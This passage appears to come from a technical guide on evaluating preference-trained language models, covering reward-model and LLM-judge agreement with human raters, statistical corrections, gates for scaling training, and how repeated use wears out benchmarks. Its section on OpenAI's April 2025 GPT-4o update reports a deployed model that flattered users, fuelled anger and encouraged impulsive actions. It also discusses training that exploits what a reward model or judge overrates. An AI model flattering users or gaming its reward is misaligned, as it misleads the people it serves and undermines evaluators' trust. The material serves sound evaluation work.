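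But reward models predicted the labelers' choices between feedback-trained summaries 62% of the time, so the labelers could still see differences that ROUGE missed. ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles a human-written reference. The labelers preferred the feedback-trained summaries to the references, so resemblance was no longer a sign of quality. The same probably applies to log probability, which measures how likely a summary is according to a model trained on human-written ones. Its agreement with the labelers also fell to 50% or below, and a larger model did not reliably help.

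Reward models trained on Reddit data were much closer to human judgment, even on news articles. The larger one agreed with labelers on 66.5% of the news comparisons, while labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%. In another test, people made small edits to improve summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

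These averages hid the reward model's bias toward longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. A model trained against that reward can raise its score by writing more.

### GDPval and its automated grader

An LLM judge reads a request and two responses and picks one. It needs no reference text, so it can in principle recognise a good answer unlike anything a person has written. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested such a judge on professional work. OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations and had them turn their own work into tasks, each with a request, any reference files and a finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the human evaluation used 220 of them.

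Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their rankings in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Few teams could afford this for even one checkpoint.

The experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. The blinding was imperfect because the team removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

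OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Opposite verdicts count as 0 agreement, and a tie against a win counts as 0.5. By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between experts.

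Random guessing would score 50%, so the five-point gap means that the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the above-chance agreement between experts (15.7 points out of 20.8). The comparison excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, such as those that required internet access or a programming language other than Python.

Agreement was highest on the weakest models, which makes the average hard to apply elsewhere. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so, ignoring ties, a program that always chose the professional's work would have agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time. A team comparing two similar checkpoints has few such easy cases. Its judge will probably do worse than a published average, which is a good reason to measure agreement on the team's own pairs.

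An agreement rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the professional's and classed about 3% of it as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An automated judge could agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still miss most of these cases. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and offer the grader as a cheaper proxy.

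### Two blind studies from 2026

Newer judges have not closed the gap in every task. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) studied whether models treat countries even-handedly, using pairs of prompts that described the same violation of international law with the two countries' roles swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how unevenly each model treated the two countries, on five scales from 0 to 3. Two people and a second judge, GLM-4.7, scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing Claude's scores. The table gives their agreement as a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

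| | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude with the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The researchers picked the other half of the pairs because the judges disagreed most on them. If two judges give very different scores, at least one must be far from any human score, so picking such pairs lowers the judges' agreement with people almost automatically. The random half is small, but it is a fairer guide to a judge's usual performance. A team that wants to know how good its judge is should therefore draw pairs at random and look at the difficult ones separately.

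The gap can be much wider on matters of taste. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared stories written from complete instructions with stories written as the instructions arrived one at a time. In 30 pairs, a language model and a blinded human rater agreed 63% of the time on which story followed the instructions better (weighted kappa 0.54), but only 40% of the time on which was better written (weighted kappa 0.08). With so few pairs, the margins of error on these percentages are about 17 points, and because each pair had only one rater, there is no human agreement rate for comparison.

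The researchers also reversed the order of the stories to test whether the judge's verdicts changed. The verdict stayed the same in 83% of pairs for writing quality and 77% for instructions. The judge was therefore at least as consistent on writing quality, where it agreed less with people, so a consistent judge may still be applying the wrong standard.

In the study's other human evaluation, three people scored each of 100 stories from 1 to 5, and here the automatic scores look much better. For structure, their correlation with the average human score was 0.63. The raters hardly agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, the reliability of an average of three ratings is

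3 × 0.20 / (1 + 2 × 0.20) = 0.43

and even a perfect predictor of the shared opinion would have a correlation of only √0.43, or about 0.66, with that average. The judge may therefore have predicted the average reader's view of structure about as well as this noisy data could show. This is only a rough calculation, because alpha also counts a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing, and averaging the same three people removes that difference. The true limit is probably higher.

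The automatic scores were less reliable on originality. They were slightly higher for stories written from piecemeal instructions, while people rated stories written from complete instructions slightly higher, though the human difference could be due to chance. If a form asks about several qualities, the team should check the automatic judge on each one, because a judge that agrees with people on structure may not agree with them on originality.

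### Self-preference, length and labels

Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by strong OpenAI models. This fits earlier evidence that language models often favour their own outputs. Strong work is also harder for everyone to judge, which could also explain the lower agreement. But the grader came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it assessed work by other companies' models, which makes self-preference more likely.

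Using a judge from a different company reduces the risk of self-preference. Abboud and colleagues used Claude as their main judge and evaluated no other Anthropic models. If a team compares two checkpoints of one model, self-preference may affect both about equally. But a judge is not independent if it, or a closely related model, also supplied the training feedback.

Automatic judges also share people's preference for longer answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judgments with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. A program that always picked the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes that had a winner, while GPT-4o as a judge matched 67.7%. When people had chosen the shorter response, GPT-4o's agreement fell to 52.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 67.3% to 52.3%.

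Some of this drop would occur even with a sensible judge. If longer responses are usually better, a judge that takes length into account will be more accurate overall but less accurate when the shorter response won. Still, the fall to near 50% means that these judges did about as well as chance when people preferred the shorter response. Those cases matter most when preference training has made a model wordier.

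The wording of the judge's instructions can also have a large effect on its accuracy. Frick and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two widely used judging prompts and pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one incorrect. It chose the correct solution in 86% of pairs with one prompt but only 63% with the other. The model and the solutions date from 2024, so the accuracy levels are out of date, but the 23-point difference came from the prompt alone. A team that reports a judge's result should therefore publish the full prompt with the model's name and validate the two together.

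Authorship labels shifted language models' choices even more than people's in the experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, so a team should test how much names affect its judge's scores. Abboud and colleagues did this by hiding the countries' names, running Claude again and comparing the two sets of scores. Agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also repeated the original run with the names visible to measure ordinary variation, and agreement was 0.99. The same test works for model names. If hiding the names changes the scores much more than repeating the run does, the judge is using the names.

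### Right about the model, wrong about the pair

A judge can be unreliable on individual pairs and still rank models well. In the Chatbot Arena data, the judge that best matched individual human votes was a group of language models voting together. It matched only 68.6% of the votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Similarly, in the study of political bias, GLM-4.7's scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's on a scale of 15, but the two judges' rankings of seven models had a correlation of 0.93.

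This happens because random errors cancel out over many pairs. Suppose people prefer the new model in a share p of comparisons, and the judge reverses a random share e of their verdicts. The judge's win rate is then

0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

If p is 60% and the judge reverses 30% of verdicts, the judge's result is 54%. This understates the lead, but with thousands of pairs the better model would still come out ahead almost every time.

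Errors that favour one model do not cancel out. Suppose the models are equally good, and the judge scores 35% of the new model's losses as wins but only 25% of its wins as losses. It still disagrees with people on 30% of pairs, but it now gives the new model a win rate of 55% instead of 50%. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this judge from one whose errors cancel out, so the team also needs to compare the average human and judge win rates on the same pairs.

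The high rank correlations also come from easy comparisons. The 20 models in the Chatbot Arena data ranged from small open models to the best models of 2024, and even a crude judge can usually tell those apart. Two checkpoints from one training run may differ by less than adjacent models in that ranking.

### Which offline scores predict the result of training

A team has to choose a reward model before training, so it would like to know which offline test predicts how good the trained model will be. Frick and colleagues answered this question by running the training.

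The team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all 128,000 responses. For every prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred example and one at a randomly chosen lower rank became the rejected example. The team used the same ranks for every reward model, trained a separate copy of Llama with DPO on each of the nine datasets, and kept everything else the same.

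The nine trained models then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors compared responses and saw the models' names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The table shows how each reward model had performed on the earlier votes and how people rated the model trained with it. Arena scores work like Elo scores, so a lead of 38 points corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

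| Reward model used for training | Matched individual votes | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | | | 1178 |
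| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the trained models were clearly better than the starting model. ArmoRM's lead was within the margin of error, and the other four scored slightly below the starting model. The largest reward model produced the lowest score, so size did not reliably predict performance.

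Accuracy on individual votes best predicted how well a reward model would work in training. Rank correlation across models had almost no predictive value. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the table, but it was the worst at predicting individual votes, and training with it did not help. During DPO, a reward model compares responses that one language model wrote to one prompt, so knowing that GPT-4o usually beats a small Llama is not useful.

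A reward model's performance on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the results of training better than its average performance did. The researchers suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. They also tested RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, and found that its scores correlated negatively with the results of training among these strong reward models. Correctness tests were better predictors, especially the one that used maths problems.

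The strongest correlation in the paper's conclusion is 0.77, but it comes from only nine trained models, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which inflates the best result. All the training used one starting model and DPO on a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning lets the model keep searching for responses that score well, so different strengths in a reward model might matter there. The result is good evidence for testing a reward model on individual pairs of similar responses, but weaker evidence for any exact forecast.

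### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A team with its own LLM judge needs a way to decide whether the judge agrees with human raters well enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether the judge represents the group of raters about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

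The analyst sets one rater aside and, for each item, checks whether the judge or that rater agrees more with the remaining raters. Suppose that over 100 items the judge is closer on 15, the rater is closer on 25, and they tie on the other 60. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well on 75% of items and the rater on 85%, which puts the judge ten points behind.

The test allows the judge to be somewhat worse because it costs less. The paper suggests an allowance of 20 points when the judge would replace experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers. The analyst then tests if the judge's shortfall is reliably smaller than the allowance:

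t = (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.062 = −1.6

The standard error of the ten-point difference is 0.062. If the true shortfall is 20 points, the result has a probability of about 5.6%, so the judge narrowly fails against this rater. With the same proportions over 200 items, the probability would be about 1.2%.

The analyst repeats the test with each rater set aside in turn and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats the allowance for at least half of the raters, or two out of three in a panel of three. The outcome depends on the number of items, so a failure may only mean that the sample was too small. A judge that passes with an allowance of 20 points may still be noticeably worse than a human.

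Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. The dataset closest to a comparison of two checkpoints was MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations. No model passed the test on this dataset. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68% of items and did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77%. Both figures may seem high, which is a reason to set a passing threshold in advance instead of judging the agreement afterwards. However, the MT-Bench items had only about two experts each, so setting one aside left a single opinion for comparison.

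On SummEval, where experts rate summaries, all six model judges failed with plain instructions. When the prompt included four rated examples, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average across repeated samples of 100 items. The examples probably taught them how the experts used the scale. Asking the models to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases. Most models passed on a summary's coherence and relevance but failed on its fluency and its consistency with the source.

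For a pilot, the main limitation of this test is that it only checks agreement item by item. A judge could pass and still be biased towards the new model by a few points, which may be as large as the whole improvement.

### Combining a judge with a small human sample

Instead of choosing between people and a judge, a team can use a small human sample to correct the judge's average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation, and Calderon and colleagues cite work from 2023 by Angelopoulos and others on corrections of this kind. The team runs the judge on many pairs, has people rate a random few, and measures how far apart the two are on the pairs they share:

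estimate = judge's win rate on many pairs + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the shared pairs)

Suppose the judge gives the new model a win rate of 0.60 on 5,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, people give it 0.54 and the judge gives it 0.59. The judge therefore overestimates the win rate by 0.05, and the corrected estimate is 0.60 + (0.54 − 0.59) = 0.55.

This removes the judge's average bias, but it isn't always more precise than ignoring the judge. The standard error has two parts:

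√(variance of judge's verdicts / 5,000 + variance of human minus judge / 400)

The first part is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and the human disagree, because each disagreement adds or subtracts a full point. If they disagree on 30% of the shared pairs, the variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.05², or 0.2975, and the standard error is about 0.028. The 400 human verdicts alone would give 0.025, so adding the 5,000 automatic verdicts would make the answer less precise. With 15% disagreement, the standard error is about 0.020 and the judge is worth including.

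In this example the two methods are equally precise at about 23% disagreement. Even the best judges in the Chatbot Arena data disagreed with 31% of individual votes, so this simple correction would often make the estimate less precise.

The remedy is to give the judge a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

estimate = human win rate + w × (judge's win rate on many pairs − judge's win rate on the shared pairs)

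With w = 1, this is the same formula as before, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The part in brackets measures if the 400 shared pairs happened to be unusually hard or easy for the new model. Here the judge gave 0.59 on the shared pairs and 0.60 on the rest, so the shared pairs may have been slightly unfavourable, and the estimate rises a little. How much it should rise depends on how closely the judge follows people. The best weight is

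w = covariance of human and judge verdicts / (variance of judge's verdicts × (1 + 400/5,000))

With 30% disagreement, w is about 0.37 and the estimate is 0.544. With 15%, w is about 0.66 and the estimate is 0.547.

| Human-judge disagreement | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Human verdicts that would be equally precise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.023 | 467 |
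| 20% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 597 |
| 15% | 0.020 | 0.018 | 731 |

The last column shows that, with 30% disagreement, the 5,400 automatic verdicts save the team 67 human ones. That may be worthwhile at less than a cent per automatic verdict, but the judge is far from replacing the raters. Running it on more pairs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would save only about six more human verdicts, raising 467 to about 473. A better judge would help much more, so the team should focus on improving the prompt or adding rated examples.

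The analyst estimates the weight, w, from the shared pairs. With a few hundred pairs, the weighted estimate will rarely be noticeably worse than the human result alone. The plan written before rating should include the formula, so that nobody can choose w to suit the result.

The 400 shared pairs must be a random sample from the same mix of prompts as the 5,000. If people rate only the pairs on which the judge's verdict seems uncertain, the gap between human and judge scores will differ from the gap on the rest. Each pair should be given to the judge in both orders, and a changed verdict should count as a tie. The correction moves the judge's scores towards the human average, so it leaves human errors in place. If raters and judge both favour longer outputs, the corrected win rate will still be biased towards length.

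### Renewing the human sample

The correction applies only to the models whose outputs people have rated. Suppose the team trains for another round and the judge's win rate rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Subtracting the old gap of five points gives 0.61, up from 0.55. But the new checkpoint may have learned more of whatever the judge overrates. If the gap has grown to 12 points, the true win rate is 0.54, and the extra training has not improved the model.

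There are good reasons to expect the gap between human and automated scores to change. ROUGE lost all its agreement with labelers between the supervised models and the feedback-trained ones, even though none of them was trained to optimise ROUGE. The GDPval grader became less reliable on stronger models from its own family. The risk of a growing gap is greatest when the judge resembles the reward model, because training then favours outputs that the judge overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation.

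A team should draw a new sample each round and calculate that round's estimate from its human verdicts, because a quick check that the gap has stayed the same can miss a real change. With 400 shared pairs in each round and 30% disagreement, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 7.6 points. The increase from five to 12 points in the example above would not be statistically significant, so a team could easily conclude that the old correction still held.

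The new sample can be smaller if the judge receives less weight, but it has to contain outputs from the new checkpoint, on prompts the team hasn't used to adjust the judge. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches people on 400 pairs, the agreement on those pairs will be too high and the gap too small. The team can use half of the human verdicts to improve the judge and the other half for the correction, as long as it splits them at random before looking at either half.

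## Deciding whether to scale the training

Almost every human evaluation contains some figure that would justify a larger run, and a team that has spent weeks on a pilot will be tempted to look for it. The team should therefore write down, before rating begins, which results would allow it to scale the training.

### Writing the gate

The main criterion is usually the lower end of the confidence interval for the win rate. With 420 prompts and three raters each, the margin of error is about 3.5 points after allowing for the design effect, so the observed win rate has to be above about 53.5% for the lower end to be above 50%. Passing this test shows that raters prefer the new model, but perhaps by too little to matter. When the larger run is expensive, the team can require the lower end to be above a threshold that represents a useful improvement, such as 53%. The observed win rate then has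 to be above about 56.5%, and the true win rate has to be about 58% for an 80% chance of passing.

The gate should also limit how much worse the model may get in areas the team won't sacrifice, usually accuracy and safety. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that losses on standard benchmarks grew as the reward rose. A small loss in a pilot may therefore grow in the full run, so the limits should be tighter than the loss the team could accept in the final model.

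Rare failures are hard to rule out. If evaluators find no unsafe responses to n prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So even if they find none on 150 sensitive prompts, the model could still respond unsafely to about one such prompt in 50.

Finally, one named person should be able to overrule the gate. That person should not be running the training and should have to give written reasons before the larger run starts. Holding a run back should take less authority than letting it through, because a few days' delay does little harm, and a tester who has read a hundred outputs may have noticed a problem that no criterion covers.

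A pilot that fails the gate doesn't always mean the end of the project.

| Decision | When it fits | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The pilot meets every criterion | Start the larger run and set a date for its first human check |
| Repeat | The interval is too wide to settle the question, or raters could tell which model was which | Collect one new sample, of a size fixed beforehand, on new prompts |
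| Change the data | Raters prefer the new model, but it exceeds a limit | Find the cause, correct the labels or the reward, and run another pilot |
| Stop | The whole interval lies below the useful margin, or a second pilot fails for the same reason | Return to the starting model |

Repeating the evaluation is the easiest option to abuse. If the two models are equally good, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of passing the main criterion by luck, and the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 7%. The gate's rules should therefore allow one repeat and specify how the team will combine the two results.

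### A pilot that wins but fails the gate

Suppose a team trains an assistant on a small set of preference comparisons and wants to know whether to collect ten times as many. Three blinded raters compare the pilot model with its starting model on each of 420 prompts. Fact-checkers, also blinded, read all 840 responses and mark those with a major error. The team wrote the second column of this table before generating any outputs.

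| Measure | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on all pairs | Lower end of the interval above 50% | 56% (52.5% to 59.5%) | Pass |
| Win rate on the length-matched half | At least 53% | 52% (47% to 57%) | Fail |
| Responses with a major factual error | Rise of no more than two points | 6% to 9% | Fail |
| Unsafe responses to 150 further prompts | None | None | Pass |

The headline result is sound, since equally good models would rarely produce a 56% win rate in a sample this large. But the win rate was 52% on the 210 pairs of similar length and 60% on the rest, where the new responses were mostly longer. The interval for this eight-point difference is about one to 15 points, so the preference probably depends partly on length. The length-matched result missed its requirement by only one point, well within the margin of error. If this were the only failure, repeating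 the comparison with more pairs would make sense.

The rise in errors is harder to dismiss. The fact-checkers found major errors in 25 of the starting model's responses and 38 of the pilot model's. Both models answered the same prompts, so an analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. If both made an error on 15 prompts, only the starting model on 10 and only the pilot model on 23, the 15 shared errors don't affect the comparison, and the interval for the rise is 0.4 to 5.8 points. An analyst who treated the responses as two separate samples would get a wider interval, from −0.5 to 6.7 points, and might call the rise insignificant.

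A good model can still exceed a limit on the observed rise by chance. With this many errors, a model that was no less accurate than its predecessor would exceed the two-point limit less than one time in ten, and a model with a true rise of four points would fall below it about as often. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below two points. A model with no real change would need about 1,540 prompts to have an 80% chance of meeting that rule, and few pilots can include that many.

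The raters probably missed many of the errors, as the raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues did, so their preference for the new model doesn't account for the errors they missed. This weakens any argument for scaling that assumes the raters saw the errors and preferred the new model anyway.

A better objection is that longer responses contain more claims. If the new responses are one and a half times as long on average, and each sentence is as reliable as before, the share with at least one error would rise from 6% to 1 − 0.94^1.5, or about 9%. Length may therefore partly explain the rise, even if the model is no less accurate sentence by sentence. But users would still receive more responses with a serious error, and more training on the same comparisons would probably make responses even longer.

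The team should change the training data. More ratings would narrow the interval around 52%, but they wouldn't remove the errors. Stopping would be premature because raters like something about the new responses. The team should read the 23 prompts on which only the pilot model went wrong. If most of the errors are in added detail, it can look for training comparisons in which labelers chose a longer response with a false statement, and have someone fact-check and relabel those comparisons. Then it should run a second pilot and test the resulting model on new prompts.

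### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar conflict between a good overall result and signs of a specific problem when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

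Before the launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and offline evaluations of abilities such as maths, coding and chat. Experienced model designers also talked to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the launch evaluations measured. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the expert testers' impressions alone, and chose to launch it.

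The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

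Later reporting suggests that the warning may have been clearer than OpenAI's account implies. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both versions, testers had doubts and managers gave more weight to the user data.

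Blinding alone would probably not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that users in the A/B test knew which version was new, and they liked the new one. A blind panel asked only for an overall preference might well have liked it too. The panel's one advantage would have been that its members were not judging replies to their own messages. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response.

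A blinded comparison designed to look for this problem would have been more likely to find it. Raters could have read conversations of several turns in which a user describes a grievance or a reckless plan, and said whether each assistant should have pushed back more. OpenAI could also have used blinding to test its experts' unease. Suppose eight testers each compared the old and new versions in 25 unlabelled conversations and wrote down their reasons. If they chose the old version in 130 of the 200 and often mentioned flattery, managers could have weighed that result against the A/B test. But reading transcripts for an afternoon can't show how weeks of such conversations affect a person in distress.

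OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

Lambert attributes the problem to OpenAI making its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations. A team that adds a reward signal should therefore also add a test to the gate for whatever that signal might over-reward. It should apply the gate to the combined model too, since changes that look harmless individually can do damage together.

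### Whether a small run predicts a large one

Even a pilot that passes every test may mislead if the full run uses a larger model, trains for longer or uses more data.

Changing the model's size is the riskiest of these changes. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised those of the two largest. A team that piloted the method on a small model and set a limit on benchmark losses would therefore have rejected a method that worked at full size.

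The ranking of methods can also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO, solved 38.7% of the test problems, and plain supervised training solved 54.4%. At 7 billion, SimPO had the best score at 85.8%, while supervised training reached 76.4%, hardly better than no further training. Part of this reversal comes from formatting, because the main score required answers in an exact form and the largest SimPO model was especially good at producing it, so the results may exaggerate how much the underlying ability changed.

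*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the choice a team faces after a pilot. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO, using the same nine combinations of learning rate and β for each, and ranked the combinations by their results on chat benchmarks scored by a language model. The rankings for the two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) agreed fairly well, as did those for the three largest (4, 8 and 14 billion). Every correlation between a model in the smaller group and one in the larger group was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

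A short run on the full-size model was a much better guide to the final ranking of settings than results from a smaller model. After about 30% of training, the ranking across all the benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on the model. For the 4-billion model, the settings that led at that point also finished first, while the best settings from the 1.7-billion model finished last. Each setting was trained only once and no human raters were involved, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the difference between the two methods is large enough to guide the design of a pilot.

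When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a different preference dataset, the settings that had been best for their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst of the nine. So a team that changes its data should search for new settings before deciding that the new data has failed.

(For choosing pretraining data, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models ranked datasets much more accurately with unusually low learning rates. Rank correlations with the large models' results rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92. Whether this helps with preference data is an open question.)

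Longer training is easier to predict when the reward is reliable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the share of maths problems a model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its progress up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

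The formula also shows how choosing a method from a short pilot can go wrong. Suppose two methods start at 20% and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 35% to 28% after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 52% to 48% after 16,000. Khatri and colleagues found such reversals between real methods and recommend comparing the fitted curves rather than the early scores.

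*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) extrapolates across model sizes in a similar way, again for maths, using models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict results for one with 72 billion. Neither approach is safe for predicting human preference. A correct maths answer stays correct however much the model is trained, but people's preference for a model's outputs can peak and then fall. The fitted curve can only level off, so it would not predict this decline.

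In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On reinforcement learning runs, the best language model's errors were 43% smaller than those of a baseline that assumed the curve would stay at its last value. The best conventional curve-fitting method's errors were 13% smaller than the baseline's. But no forecaster could reliably identify runs that would later fail, so a smooth reward curve in the pilot is a poor reason to skip human checks during the full run.

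More preference data may also help less than a team expects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the best achievable quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The experiments ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and under this formula half of the improvement over that range arrives by about 10,000. The exact figure won't carry over, because the experiments used a simulated score instead of human judgment and improved the models' outputs by picking the best of many responses rather than by training. Still, if a team's pilot already used 10,000 comparisons, ten times as many may not turn a 56% win rate into a decisive one.

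The safest pilot therefore uses the full-size model and covers roughly the first third of the planned training. If it passes, the team should apply the same gate at later stages of the full run. The team should budget for those later checks from the start.

### How repeated use wears out a test

A team that applies its gate several times has to keep the test from becoming part of the training. Chatbot Arena shows how this can happen even when voters don't know which models they are judging. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in one month before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish the best score and withhold the others, so a published score might owe something to luck. Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising its share of the training mix from zero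 to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. (Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

Even without such training, a test becomes less reliable as the team responds to its results. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the loss of reliability depends on how many qualities the test reports. With a fixed number of qualities, the size of the test set needed to keep the best scores accurate grows with the logarithm of the number of models tried. With many qualities, it can grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

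Allouah and Duchi then attacked four public benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that chose at random between two existing models, and using the feedback to build a final system. When the feedback showed results for separate tasks, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials on average. When the feedback reported only new overall records, this happened in 49%. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi cite a study of over a hundred machine learning competitions that found little harm from ordinary reuse. For a team that runs ten human evaluations, reusing the questions is much less of a risk than people reading the prompts and adjusting the training to suit them.

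The team has to read individual results to learn why a pilot failed. It can retire a prompt from the gate as soon as anyone has used its result to change the training, and still use it as a development prompt. If fresh prompts are scarce, the team can split its pool repeatedly, choosing the best candidate on one part and scoring it on the other, as in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Labeling prompts "held out" doesn't guarantee that they were kept separate. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, acknowledges that its 38 held-out scenarios were published and scored like all the others, and that 20 scenarios in the final test had already been used to help decide what the benchmark would measure.

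If the team adds evaluation ratings to its preference data, the prompts and raters are no longer independent of the training, and the team should replace both.

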